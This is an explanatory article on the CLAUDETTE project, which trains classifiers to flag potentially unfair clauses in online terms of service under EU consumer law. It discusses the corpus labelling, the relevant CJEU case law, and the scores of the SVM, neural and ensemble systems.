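# CLAUDETTE: automated detection of unfair clauses in online terms of service

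## The EU rule on unfair terms and the first attempts to automate the search, 1993 to 2017

CLAUDETTE, short for "automated clause detecter", is a research project at the Law Department of the European University Institute in Florence. Its members train software to find clauses that may be unfair under European Union consumer law in terms of service, the standard contracts that online services draft and users must accept without changes. Lawyers and computer scientists built the project. The lawyers included Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, Przemysław Pałka and Francesca Lagioia, who were at the institute when the work began, and Giuseppe Contissa and Giovanni Sartor of the University of Bologna. The computer scientists were Marco Lippi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and Paolo Torroni of Bologna. The institute funded the work through Micklitz, according to the project's central paper,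 *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Pałka and colleagues, 2019). The long-term aim is a tool that anyone could use to check a contract before accepting it, though the project's website still describes the technology as experimental.

### The Directive's test

The legal rule comes from the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993), or the Directive. Under Article 3, a term is unfair if it was not individually negotiated and it causes a "significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations" to the consumer's detriment, "contrary to the requirement of good faith". Terms of service almost always meet the first condition, because a term counts as not negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence its substance. A business that claims a term was individually negotiated has to prove it. Any real dispute is therefore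 about imbalance and good faith, and the Directive provides no measure of either.

The Directive's Annex contains an "indicative and non-exhaustive list" of 17 kinds of term that may be unfair. Several are familiar from online platforms' terms: a right for the business to change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, a right to end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, and a limit on liability for a consumer's death or injury. A term is not automatically unfair because it is on the list, and terms missing from the list may also be unfair. Member states may go further than the Directive and keep lists of terms that are always unfair.

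One of the Annex's exceptions shows how hard it can be to judge a clause by itself. A business may reserve the right to change an open-ended contract if it must give the consumer reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. The sentence "we may revise these terms" can therefore be harmless in one contract and suspect in another, depending on the other terms. Article 4 requires any assessment of a term to consider the nature of the service, the circumstances in which the consumer entered the contract and all the contract's other terms. It excludes the price and main subject of the contract from assessment, provided that the wording is plain. Software that processes one sentence at a time has very little of the context that Article 4 requires.

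Article 6 gives consumers strong protection on paper. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without it. A business cannot avoid this rule by choosing the law of a country outside the EU, at least where the contract has a close connection with the member states.

### Two forms of control, and why unfair clauses survive

A court can rule a clause unfair by two routes. In the first, individual control, a consumer goes to court over his or her own contract, and the court can find a clause unfair even if the consumer never raised the point. This depends on consumers suing, and hardly any do. Most have not read the clause. Lippi and colleagues cite an estimate that reading privacy policies alone would take an internet user more than 200 hours a year. Even a user who read them would gain little bargaining power, since the only choice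 is to accept the contract or do without the service.

Abstract control is meant to fill the gap by letting an agency or a consumer organisation ask for a review of a standard clause without a dispute over one consumer's contract. Article 7 of the Directive obliges every member state to provide such a procedure, and the claimant may proceed against several companies in the same sector at once. In an individual dispute, a court gives a doubtful term the reading most favourable to the consumer, but Article 5 excludes this rule from abstract control. Otherwise a company could defend a vague clause by pointing to its mildest possible meaning, then leave it in the contract, where it would still deter customers who assume the harshest one.

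Unfair clauses were still widespread in 2017, even though somebody in each country had the authority to challenge them. *Automated Detection of Unfair Clauses in Online Consumer Contracts* (Lippi, Pałka et al., 2017) names Google, Facebook and Twitter among the companies that used them, and says that consumer organisations have the legal competence to fight such terms but lack the resources. Authorities did sometimes act. In March 2017 the European Commission and the national consumer authorities jointly asked social media companies to comply with EU consumer rules. But there are a great many contracts, companies rewrite them often, and somebody has to read every new version.

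Weak penalties probably played a part too. In 2017 some countries fined companies for unfair terms and others did not. The European Union has since added an article on penalties, which requires the maximum fine in certain coordinated cross-border cases to be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. But member states may limit penalties to terms that national law treats as unfair in all circumstances, or to companies that keep using a term after a final decision against it. In states that do so, a company risks no fine for most doubtful clauses until someone has found them and won a case, so enforcement still depends on the few people who read the terms.

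Micklitz, Pałka and Panagis (2017) argued in *The Empire Strikes Back* that software could take over some of that reading, assisting lawyers without replacing them. They divided the work that comes before a case of abstract control into four tasks: choosing which contracts to examine, searching them for suspect clauses, assessing whether each suspect clause is unfair, and drafting the case file and opening proceedings. CLAUDETTE automates only the search for suspect clauses. A senior lawyer would start from a short list of marked sentences and would still make every legal judgement.

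This explains why the project's papers speak of *potentially* unfair clauses. The term covers both clauses that clearly breach the Directive and clauses that arguably do. The Court of Justice of the EU or another competent body has ruled on a few kinds of clause, such as one that sends a consumer's lawsuit to a court in another country. Many others have never been ruled on, and a consumer organisation may want to bring a case to find out whether such a clause is fair. Fairness can also depend on context. Lippi and colleagues give the example of a contract that either side may end at will. Both sides have the same right, but the user might lose purchased apps or an email address with the account. Since the software cannot settle such questions, it makes sense to use it only to find clauses that may be unfair.

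### uTerms: rules written by hand

Micklitz, Pałka and Panagis presented their argument with a program called uTerms, which uses hand-written rules and no machine learning. They read contracts, noted phrases that recurred in suspect clauses, and turned them into rules of the form IF the text contains X, THEN mark it as Y. To give an invented example, a rule might mark a sentence as a clause on unilateral termination if it contains "we may terminate" and, a few words later, "at any time". They built this dictionary of rules from 20 contracts totaling about 109,000 words. It covered five kinds of clause: changes to the contract by the provider, termination by the provider, limits on liability, choice of law, and choice of court.

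uTerms found every potentially unfair clause that a human reader had found in the contracts. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, and Micklitz and colleagues were candid about one reason. They attached an "important caveat" that other readers might not agree with all their choices, since deciding what is potentially unfair involves evaluation. I would be more worried, as a user, by something else: the authors had written the rules with these very contracts in front of them.

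A rule copied from a sentence will match that sentence, but an agency needs to know how well the rule works on contracts that nobody has read yet.

A hand-written rule matches only the wording that its author foresaw, so a rule about terminating at any time misses a clause that says "discontinue your access whenever we see fit". Experts must therefore keep reading new contracts to find such gaps and update the dictionary, which is part of the work that the program was supposed to relieve. Lippi and colleagues, who include all three creators of uTerms, called its results promising but the approach labour-intensive, and judged that it struggled with the variety of language in terms of service and the speed at which that language changes.

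### The pilot of 2017

The alternative was to use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new text, and let it work out which words indicate an unfair clause. Lippi, Torroni and some of their colleagues had already trained one to find claims in legal documents, and in the 2017 pilot study the group applied the same approach to contracts. The lawyers supplied the examples. In the terms of service of 20 online platforms, among them Amazon, Dropbox, Netflix and Spotify, they marked eight kinds of clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. For training, Lippi and colleagues merged the two unfair grades into one positive class. Of the 5,103 sentences in the 20 contracts, 333 were positive, or about one in fifteen.

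With so few positives, a program that never flagged anything would be right more than 93% of the time, so the share of correct answers is a useless score. The pilot used three other measures. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the lawyers had labelled potentially unfair. Recall is the share of sentences labelled potentially unfair that the program flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low.

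In a hypothetical contract of 100 sentences, lawyers have labelled 10 as potentially unfair. The classifier flags 12 sentences, including 8 of those 10. Its precision is 8/12, or 0.67, because four flags were false alarms. Its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, because it missed two of the sentences the lawyers labelled. Its F1 score is 0.73.

The group used leave-one-document-out testing. They trained the classifier on 19 of the 20 contracts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each contract had been held out once. Every score therefore comes from a contract that was not used in training, whereas uTerms had not been tested on held-out contracts. The table gives the averages over the 20 contracts.

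| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SVM for all kinds of clause | 0.620 | 0.715 | 0.648 |
| Eight SVMs, one for each kind | 0.576 | 0.621 | 0.582 |
| Tree kernel (compares grammatical structure) | 0.571 | 0.665 | 0.603 |
| Flagging at random | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.138 |

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The SVM here used single words and pairs of words as its input. Calculating F1 directly from the listed precision and recall gives 0.664 for the single SVM, which differs from the reported figure because the group calculated F1 for each contract and then took the average. The bottom row shows that a classifier can reach perfect recall if false alarms are ignored.

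The average contract in the pilot had about 255 sentences, 17 of them positive. At the rates of the single SVM, which gave the best result, the program would flag roughly 19 sentences, of which 12 would be correct, and miss five positive ones. A lawyer could then read 19 sentences instead of 255. Lippi and colleagues thought this might already be good enough for practical use. That seems right for a consumer organisation looking for a case to bring, because 12 candidates are plenty and a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss. But five missed clauses out of 17 are far too many for a consumer who wants to know whether a contract is safe to accept.

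The group had not expected the simple method to win. Tree kernels had done well in the related task of finding claims and arguments, but here a sentence's grammar was a poorer guide than its vocabulary. The eight specialised SVMs also did worse, which is even more surprising. A sentence counted as unfair if any one of them flagged it, which should favour recall, yet recall fell from 0.715 to 0.621. Lippi and colleagues inferred that unfair clauses of different kinds share a common vocabulary. A program trained on all of them can use what it learns from termination clauses to spot an arbitration clause, whereas one trained to find only arbitration clauses has few examples and treats all other unfair clauses as negatives.

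The results by kind of clause fit this explanation fairly well. For the two kinds that were hardest to detect under either method, the single SVM had higher recall than the specialists: 0.531 against 0.344 for arbitration clauses, and 0.579 against 0.342 for clauses that treat mere use of a service as acceptance of its terms. The authors write that every kind benefited from the others, but recall for clauses on the choice of court was 0.826 with both methods. With only 20 contracts, the advantage of pooling may be due as much to the shortage of examples as to the language of unfair terms.

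When Lippi and colleagues checked the program's false alarms, they found that some were unfair clauses the lawyers had overlooked in the long and complex contracts. They do not give a count, so readers cannot correct the scores, but the true precision must have been somewhat higher than 0.620. Recall is harder to adjust, because an unfair clause that both the lawyers and the program missed was counted as a correct answer, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

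## Fifty contracts and eight kinds of clause: the labelled corpus, 2018 to 2019

For the 2019 paper, the group enlarged its corpus of contracts labelled by lawyers from 20 in the pilot to 50. Lippi and colleagues chose terms of service from major online platforms, based on each service's number of users, global relevance and age. The corpus covers Google, Facebook, Amazon, the dating app Tinder, the food delivery company Deliveroo and several makers of mobile games. If a company had published more than one version of its terms, the group used the latest one that European customers could find online.

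That choice affected which clauses the corpus contained. Twitter's separate terms for EU residents, for example, had no clause on jurisdiction, choice of law or arbitration. But Amazon's contract, though available to Europeans, seems to be an American one, because the arbitration clause that Lippi and colleagues quote from it mentions small claims courts and the US Federal Arbitration Act.

The 50 contracts also came from fewer than 50 companies. Facebook owned Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus, and Microsoft owned Skype and LinkedIn. If sister companies share lawyers or templates, the training data may include sentences very similar to those in a held-out contract from the same group.

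### Eight kinds of clause and three grades

In 2016, the legal scholars Loos and Luzak identified five of the eight kinds of clause as potentially unfair terms that often appear in online services: jurisdiction, choice of law, limitation of liability, unilateral change and unilateral termination. The project added arbitration, the removal of a user's content, and "contract by using", where a person accepts the terms merely by using the service. The annotators marked each clause with a tag for its kind and a grade: 1 for clearly fair, 2 for potentially unfair and 3 for clearly unfair. The table gives their rules. A dash means that Lippi and colleagues describe no clause of that kind with that grade.

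| Kind of clause | What it does | Clearly fair (1) | Potentially unfair (2) | Clearly unfair (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Names the courts that will hear disputes | Consumers can sue where they live | – | Disputes go to another city or country |
| Choice of law | Names the law that governs the contract | Law of the consumer's country of residence | Any other law | – |
| Limitation of liability | Limits or excludes the provider's duty to pay damages | Confirms the liability that the provider cannot exclude | Covers broad kinds of loss or cause, or applies as far as the law permits | Covers physical injury, intentional damage or gross negligence |
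| Unilateral change | Lets the provider change the terms or the service | – | Always | – |
| Unilateral termination | Lets the provider suspend or end the service or contract | – | States reasons | Any time, for any or no reason, or without notice |
| Contract by using | Binds people who merely use the service | – | Always | – |
| Content removal | Lets the provider change or delete a user's content, including in-app purchases | – | States conditions | At full discretion, for any or no reason, or without notice or a way to retrieve the content |
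| Arbitration | Sends disputes to an arbitrator before any court | Fully optional (no examples in the corpus) | Other arbitration clauses | Takes place outside the consumer's country, or rests on the arbitrator's discretion instead of law |

The dashes in the "clearly fair" column greatly affect what the software has to learn. Four kinds of clause have no fair grade, and the corpus contains no fully optional arbitration clause, so for five of the eight kinds every clause on the subject counts as positive. Those five account for 703 of the corpus's 1,137 labels. A classifier can find these clauses by recognising their subject, such as termination, without judging whether they are fair. Only for jurisdiction, choice of law and liability does it have the harder task of separating fair from unfair clauses on the same subject.

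The missing grade also means that some positive examples are fairly mild. Dropbox reserved the right to suspend users, with notice, if they broke the terms, put others at real risk of harm, or left an unpaid account unused for a year. The Directive's Annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds. A court might well accept Dropbox's clause, since it promises notice and lists reasons. The annotators marked it potentially unfair. Academia.edu, a site for sharing research papers, reserved the right to end its service and terms at any time without notice, and the annotators marked that clause clearly unfair. The group merged the two unfair grades for training, as it had in the pilot, so the classifier learned to treat both clauses alike.

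The difference between the two unfair grades is sometimes small. Facebook could remove any content that it believed violated its policies. This clause was graded potentially unfair because it stated a condition, even though the condition was Facebook's own belief. Spotify could remove content for any reason or none, so its clause was graded clearly unfair.

A clause can also belong to two kinds and receive opposite grades. The games company Rovio reserved the right to choose between the courts where the user lived and arbitration in Helsinki. The annotators marked this clause clearly unfair as arbitration and clearly fair as jurisdiction. The second grade is hard to defend, because the user had no right to insist on the local court. It doesn't affect the detection task, though, since the arbitration label already makes the sentence positive.

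### The Dropbox clause on courts

Under Dropbox's terms, lawsuits "will be brought in the federal or state courts of San Francisco County". The annotators marked this sentence clearly unfair. The next sentence made an exception for people who live in countries, such as EU member states, whose laws let consumers sue in their local courts, and the annotators marked it clearly fair. Their rule was to grade each part of a longer clause separately.

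The two sentences together let a Dropbox user in Bologna sue in Bologna, so a lawyer who reads both comes to a different view from one who reads only the first. Lippi and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a potentially unfair jurisdiction clause might be fair if a paragraph with suitable exceptions follows it. Yet under the labels, a program is wrong if it leaves the San Francisco sentence unflagged because of the exception.

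The separate labels have some merit, because the exception does not tell users what their own country's law provides, and some may stop reading at the mention of San Francisco, before they reach the exception. The flag is useful to a consumer organisation in any case, since its lawyer will read the marked sentence and the one below it. But a consumer who sees only a highlighted sentence could easily conclude that Dropbox had taken away a right that its terms preserved.

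### How well the case law supports the labels

Even a grade of "clearly unfair" is the annotators' opinion, since only a court or another competent body can rule on whether a clause is unfair. But some grades have much better legal support than others.

For jurisdiction clauses, the group relied on *Murciano Quintero* (2000), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) that lawyers call Océano, after a company that sold encyclopaedias. Océano and another seller had sued five customers in Barcelona over unpaid instalments. Their contracts gave jurisdiction to the courts of Barcelona, where the sellers had their main offices and none of the customers lived. The Court held that a clause giving exclusive jurisdiction to the courts where the seller has its main office is unfair if the parties have not individually negotiated it. It reasoned that the cost of appearing in a distant court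 could lead a consumer to abandon any defence when the sum at stake was small, while the seller could conveniently handle all its litigation in one place.

All five customers lived in Spain, so the argument is stronger for a European whose contract names a court in California. The judgment also confirmed that national courts can raise the point themselves, and by *Pannon GSM* (2009) the CJEU was treating this as an obligation too.

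The case law on unilateral change is less favourable to the paper. Lippi and colleagues say they marked all such clauses potentially unfair because the CJEU had not yet ruled on them. By 2019 it had issued at least two closely related judgments. According to Lexgo's *ECJ opens door on possible class actions in consumer law*, the Invitel case of 2012 concerned a Hungarian telephone company that had introduced a term letting it charge customers "money order fees" retroactively. Its contracts did not specify how it would calculate the fees. In RWE Vertrieb, a 2013 case about a German gas supplier that had raised its prices four times, the CJEU accepted that a supplier with open-ended contracts has a legitimate interest in changing its charges. But a term that allows this must satisfy the requirements of good faith, balance and transparency.

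In practice the contract has to state the reason for a price change and how it is calculated, so that customers can foresee how a change may affect them. Customers must also have a real chance to leave, and a formal right to cancel is not enough if there is no other supplier. *Transparency revisited*, Leone's note on the two cases, credits them with substantive progress on what transparency requires of price-change clauses in long-term contracts.

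Both cases were about prices, and many of the 50 platforms charge their users nothing, so the paper's statement is defensible if it refers only to changes in a platform's other terms or in the service itself. Even so, the annotators could have used the Court's criteria. Twitter's clause let the company revise its terms "from time to time" and listed no reasons, so it would probably fail those criteria. The corpus gives it the same label as a clause that lists reasons, promises notice and leaves the user free to leave, which would have a good chance of passing.

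The category also combines changes to a contract's terms with changes to the characteristics of the service, which the Annex treats separately. In open-ended contracts, the Annex lets a provider change the terms if it gives consumers notice and they are free to end the contract, but this exception does not cover changes to the characteristics of the service.

The Court had already ruled on a choice-of-law clause in Amazon's standard terms. Amazon's company in Luxembourg had told consumers in other countries that Luxembourg law would apply to their purchases, and the Austrian consumer association VKI challenged the clause. Under EU rules, such a choice cannot deprive consumers of the mandatory protection of their home country's law. According to the CJEU's case-law fact sheet *Electronic Commerce and Contractual Obligations* (2020), the Court held in 2016 that a clause like Amazon's is unfair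 insofar as it gives the impression that only the chosen law applies and does not mention that protection.

Lippi and colleagues gave a different reason for calling these clauses potentially unfair, which was that the assessment depends on matters outside the clause, such as how much protection the chosen law offers. After the Amazon ruling, the main issue is whether the contract misleads the consumer about which law applies, and that depends largely on wording. Facebook's clause, which subjected the contract and any claim between Facebook and the user to California law, seems a strong candidate for "clearly unfair", at least if nothing nearby corrected the impression it gave. A clause that named a foreign law and then explained the consumer's rights at home would probably be fair, but it would count as potentially unfair under the annotators' rule.

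The Court confirmed its position in October 2019 and September 2023 (Segger-Piening, 2025, *Choice of Law and Ex-Post Effects of Pre-Contractual Information*). Many scholars have criticised the Amazon judgment's reasoning as vague, and Segger-Piening agrees that the clause was simple and clearly worded. Its fault was that it didn't mention the rights customers have under their home law, so customers who believe that only Luxembourg law applies may never assert them.

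Amazon had chosen the law of a member state, whereas many of the 50 contracts chose that of California. The legal route is harder for the Californian contracts because a court normally applies the chosen law to judge whether consent to that choice is valid, and the law of a country outside the EU has no equivalent of the Directive's transparency rule as the Court interprets it. Segger-Piening proposes relying on Article 6 of the Directive, which prevents a choice of non-EU law from removing the Directive's protection.

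In a 2023 case about a membership contract under Swiss law, the Court gave consumers further support by holding that a national court must apply its own country's version of the Directive if the consumer habitually lives in that country. *Protecting EU Consumers from Unfair Terms* (2023), a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), calls this conclusion "most remarkable" and compares the protection to a shield that consumers carry with them.

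The paper's claim that the Court had never assessed a contract-by-using clause appears to be right. The closest case in the CJEU fact sheet is El Majdoub, from 2015, about a car sold through a website. The Court upheld a jurisdiction agreement because the buyer had expressly accepted the terms by clicking a box. Someone who merely uses a service has not expressly accepted the terms, so the ruling gives some support to an argument that these clauses are unfair, but it does not decide the matter.

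The group based its "clearly unfair" grade for liability clauses on the Annex, which mentions death and personal injury but does not name intentional damage or gross negligence. The Annex also lists terms that *may* be unfair, so on its own it does not justify the word "clearly".

The two unfair grades form one class in training, so moving Facebook's California clause from potentially to clearly unfair would not affect the classifier. Mistakes between "clearly fair" and either unfair grade do affect it. A program trained on these labels will learn to flag as unfair change clauses that meet the Court's criteria and choice-of-law clauses that inform consumers properly.

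### The corpus in numbers

The 50 contracts contain 12,011 sentences, of which 1,032 (8.6%) are positive. The average contract has about 240 sentences, 21 of them positive. Before their experiments, Lippi and colleagues discarded fragments of fewer than five words, such as headings, which left 9,414 sentences and raised the positive share to 11.0%.

| Kind of clause | Labels | Contracts containing it |
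|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 296 | 49 |
| Unilateral termination | 236 | 48 |
| Unilateral change | 188 | 49 |
| Content removal | 118 | 45 |
| Contract by using | 117 | 48 |
| Choice of law | 70 | 47 |
| Jurisdiction | 68 | 40 |
| Arbitration | 44 | 28 |

There are 1,137 labels, more than the number of positive sentences, because one sentence can have several. For example, a single sentence might give a company the right to change its service and to close an account.

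Seven of the eight kinds of clause appear in at least 40 of the 50 contracts, so a consumer could hardly have avoided them by choosing a different platform. The eighth, arbitration, appears in only 28. It also has the fewest examples for a classifier to learn from, at 44, while liability clauses average about six in each contract that has any.

The share of positive sentences ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's contract to 16.2% in the contract of TrueCaller, an app that identifies callers. These percentages are a poor way to rank companies by fairness, because a company can lower its percentage by writing a longer contract, and a single sentence that excludes liability for injury may matter more to a user than five about changes to the service.

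### How far the labels can be trusted

Three annotators worked on the 50 contracts and wrote the guidelines together. They revised the labels several times, and some corrections came from examining the mistakes of early versions of the classifier. This was a sensible way to find oversights, since the pilot had already revealed unfair clauses the lawyers had missed, but it may also have inflated the later scores.

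Suppose a classifier flags 100 sentences and the labels confirm 80 of them. The lawyers reread the 20 false alarms, decide that five are potentially unfair, and correct the labels. Precision rises from 0.80 to 0.85 although the program has not changed. If the lawyers are right about all five, 0.85 is the more accurate figure. But they reread only the sentences where the program's output differs from their labels, so nobody rereads an unfair clause that both missed. Knowing the program's prediction may also influence the lawyers in borderline cases. Holding out a contract during training does not remove this problem, because the lawyers may already have adjusted its labels. Lippi and colleagues do not report how many labels they changed.

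The annotators had also worked together so closely that comparing their labels on the 50 contracts would not have meant much. The group therefore had two people study the final guidelines and label 10 more contracts independently. These were the terms of Alibaba, Badoo, eDreams, Goodreads, Groupon, Mozilla, Ryanair, Shazam, Slack and Zalando's UK shop. This set leans more towards ordinary commerce than the main corpus, with an airline, a travel agency and several shops, so it is also a useful second test for the classifiers.

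The group compared the two annotators' labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is high here because there are so few positives. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of sentences on which the annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each distributed the same number of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.871, which by a common convention counts as "almost perfect".

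In a hypothetical example, two lawyers read 1,000 sentences and each marks 86 as positive, about the rate in the main corpus. Both mark the same 76, and each marks 10 that the other does not, so they agree on 980 sentences and p_o is 0.980. The agreement expected by chance is 0.086² + 0.914², or 0.843. Kappa is then 0.137/0.157, or 0.87, close to the reported value. If one lawyer's labels served as the answer key for the other's, precision and recall would both be 76/86, or 0.88. The paper does not specify whether the reported figure refers to the same yes-or-no decision. If it does, a classifier with an F1 of about 0.88 would agree with a lawyer roughly as well as a second lawyer does.

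High agreement shows that two trained people can apply the guidelines consistently. Some of the rules make this easy. A unilateral change clause has only one possible grade, so anyone who recognises one will grade it correctly. Kappa does not measure whether a court would agree with the guidelines, and there are reasons to doubt that it always would on choice of law and unilateral change. Later work has kept the same reading of the law. Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024), in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*, extended a 2021 corpus that already used the eight kinds and three grades, along with a ninth kind for terms that treat accepting the contract as accepting the privacy policy. They relied on the same experts for the labels.

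## The classifiers and what they achieved, 2019

Lippi and colleagues used the 50 labelled contracts for two tasks. In detection, a system decides whether a sentence contains a potentially unfair clause of any kind, and in categorisation, it decides which of the eight kinds an unfair sentence belongs to. The group tested eight detection systems as in the pilot, by holding out one contract at a time. They trained each system on four fifths of the other 49 contracts and used the rest to choose its settings. Each system learned from about 39 contracts, which contained roughly 800 potentially unfair sentences.

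### Words, weights and a boundary

An SVM needs numbers as input, so the group turned each sentence into a "bag of words", a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The entry is zero if the sentence does not contain the word. Otherwise it is usually the word's TF-IDF score (term frequency times inverse document frequency), for which Sebastiani (2002), in *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, gives the standard formula:

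tfidf(t, d) = #(t, d) × log(N / n)

Here #(t, d) is the number of times the term t occurs in the text d, N is the number of texts in the training set, and n is the number of those texts that contain t. CLAUDETTE classifies sentences, so each "text" is one sentence. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 training sentences contain "the" and only 10 contain "discretion". In a new sentence with three occurrences of "the" and one of "discretion", "the" scores 3 × log(1,000/800), or 0.29 with logarithms to base 10, while "discretion" scores log(1,000/10), or 2, because it is much rarer in the training set.

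A bag of words ignores order, so "the user may sue the provider" and "the provider may sue the user" produce the same list. The group added an entry for every pair of neighbouring words to recover some of the order, and did the same for parts of speech such as nouns and verbs.

A linear SVM multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and flags the sentence if the total is above zero. If the weights are 0.8 for "discretion", −0.1 for "the" and zero for all other words, and the constant is −1, the sentence above scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.29 × 0.1 − 1, or 0.57, so the SVM flags it.

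Each sentence is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and training finds the weights that define a flat boundary through that space. Of the boundaries that separate the positive training sentences from the negative ones, the SVM picks the one with the widest margin on either side. As Sebastiani notes, only a small set of training examples, the support vectors, determines where this boundary lies. Real sentences seldom separate cleanly, so training minimises ½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ, where w is the list of weights and ξᵢ measures how far sentence i falls on the wrong side of its margin. The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the first term favours a wide margin, and C sets how heavily each violation counts. C was the only setting the group had to tune for its ordinary SVMs.

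SVMs were a good starting point because Joachims (1998), in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, had found that they substantially outperformed the best text classifiers of the time and worked well across many different tasks. As in the pilot, the group built both a single SVM for all kinds of unfair clause and a combined system of eight classifiers, each for one kind. The combined system flags a sentence if any of the eight does.

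### Grammar, word order and neighbouring sentences

Tree kernels compare sentences by their grammar. A parser breaks each sentence into a tree of nested phrases, and the kernel counts the fragments that two trees share. "We may terminate your account" and "You may update your profile" have trees of the same shape, though only the first might be unfair to consumers. The fragments can include words, so a tree kernel also takes some account of vocabulary.

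The group also trained two neural networks, which take the words of a sentence in order. Both represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust those numbers during training. The convolutional network passes 64 filters over the sentence, three words at a time. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, and later layers combine the responses into a decision. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary, so an early "not" can affect how it treats a later "liable".

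All these systems classify each sentence separately. But unfair clauses often run over several consecutive sentences, so a doubtful sentence between two unfair ones is more likely to be unfair. The SVM-HMM, which combines an SVM with a hidden Markov model, takes this pattern into account by labelling the whole contract at once. It scores a sequence of labels by how well each label fits its sentence and the labels before it. In the group's version, each label could depend on the previous two.

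A contract of 200 sentences has 2²⁰⁰ possible label sequences, far too many to score one by one. *Hidden Markov Support Vector Machines*, which introduced the method, uses Viterbi decoding, which goes through the sentences in order and keeps only the best label sequence leading to each combination of recent labels. Lippi's group tried one SVM-HMM for all unfair sentences and a combined system of eight, again one for each kind of unfair sentence.

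Finally, the group built an ensemble of the five best-scoring systems. Neither neural network was among them. The ensemble flags a sentence if at least three of the five systems do.

### The scores

Lippi and colleagues ran every system on the 9,414 sentences of five words or more. The table gives their averages over the 50 contracts.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.769 |
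| Eight SVMs combined | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.781 |
| Tree kernels | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Convolutional network | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| LSTM | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| Single SVM-HMM | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| Eight SVM-HMMs combined | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.757 |
| Ensemble, three votes of five | 0.826 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| Flagging at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |

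The 2018 preprint by Lippi and colleagues has slightly different scores for the ensemble and the two combined systems. The accepted text still gives the precision of the combined SVMs as "above 80%", which was true of the preprint's 0.806 but not of the final 0.798.

In the 2017 pilot, the single SVM clearly beat the eight specialists, with an F1 of 0.648 against 0.582. With 50 contracts, the specialists led by 0.012, which is a small difference for averages reported without margins of error. The specialists had gained 0.199 and the single SVM 0.121, which suggests that the specialists had too few training examples in the pilot. But other things had also changed, including the contracts and the use of parts of speech.

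A user might reasonably prefer either the single SVM, which finds more of the unfair sentences, or the combined SVM, which raises fewer false alarms. The combined SVM-HMM raises the fewest, with 86% of its flags correct, but it misses almost a third of the sentences the lawyers had marked.

The ensemble beat its best member by a modest 0.024. As Lippi and colleagues point out, this shows that the members' mistakes differed at least somewhat. They also note that the ordinary SVMs did better on some contracts and the SVM-HMMs on others. Still, the five systems were far from independent, since they learned from the same sentences and four of them relied on much the same word features. Sebastiani had warned that a committee of classifiers works best when its members are as independent as possible, and reported mixed results for committees in text classification. If five systems were each right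 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time.

But the group chose the ensemble's members after seeing how each system had scored on these same 50 contracts. Holding out one contract at a time does not correct for that choice, so 0.805 is probably a little too high. I doubt the effect is large, because they were picking five systems out of only seven.

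### Why vocabulary was enough

To see what the single SVM had learned, the group listed word pairs that were much more frequent in its positive support vectors than in its negative ones. The 12 pairs they report include "sole discretion", "any time", "reserves the", "at any", "liable for" and "for any". Academia.edu's clause on ending its service without notice contains six of the 12.

Most of these pairs are not specific to one kind of clause. A company can reserve the right to change the terms, delete a photo or close an account at any time, in its sole discretion. Lawyers draft such clauses with stock phrases, so a program that counts phrases will do well as long as they keep using them.

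Several of the pairs include words like "the", "for" and "at". According to Sebastiani, developers of text classifiers almost always removed such words before training because they reveal nothing about a text's topic. Doing so here would have removed "at any" and "for any" from the features, although in a contract these words help to show how broad a power is.

Vocabulary was also useful because of how the clauses were labelled. For five of the eight kinds of clause, a program only has to recognise the topic, which the words usually indicate well. Grammar adds less, as the pilot had already suggested.

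The neural networks scored lower, and Lippi and colleagues suggest that the small training set may explain why. The convolutional network represents each word by 64 numbers, so a vocabulary of, say, 5,000 words would give it 320,000 numbers to learn in that layer alone, with only about 800 positive sentences to learn from. Starting from embeddings trained on other text did not help. The results are therefore weak evidence of how neural networks would perform with more data, and the group planned to try more sophisticated ones. Its later survey, *The Force Awakens* (Lippi, Contissa and colleagues, 2020), still credits classic methods with good performance on terms of service, but concludes that privacy policies are more complex and need more sophisticated methods.

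### Ten new contracts

The 10 extra contracts labelled by two new annotators give the best evidence of how the ensemble would perform in practice. On these, its precision was 0.782, its recall 0.708 and its F1 0.736. Recall fell by 0.089, about twice as much as precision.

In a contract of 200 sentences, 22 of them unfair, the ensemble would flag about 21 sentences at the rates for the 50 contracts. About 18 of those would be unfair, and it would miss four other unfair sentences. At the rates for the new contracts, it would flag about 20, of which 16 would be unfair, and miss six. Either way, a lawyer who read only the flagged sentences would read about a tenth of the contract. With the lower scores, the lawyer would mainly miss more unfair clauses.

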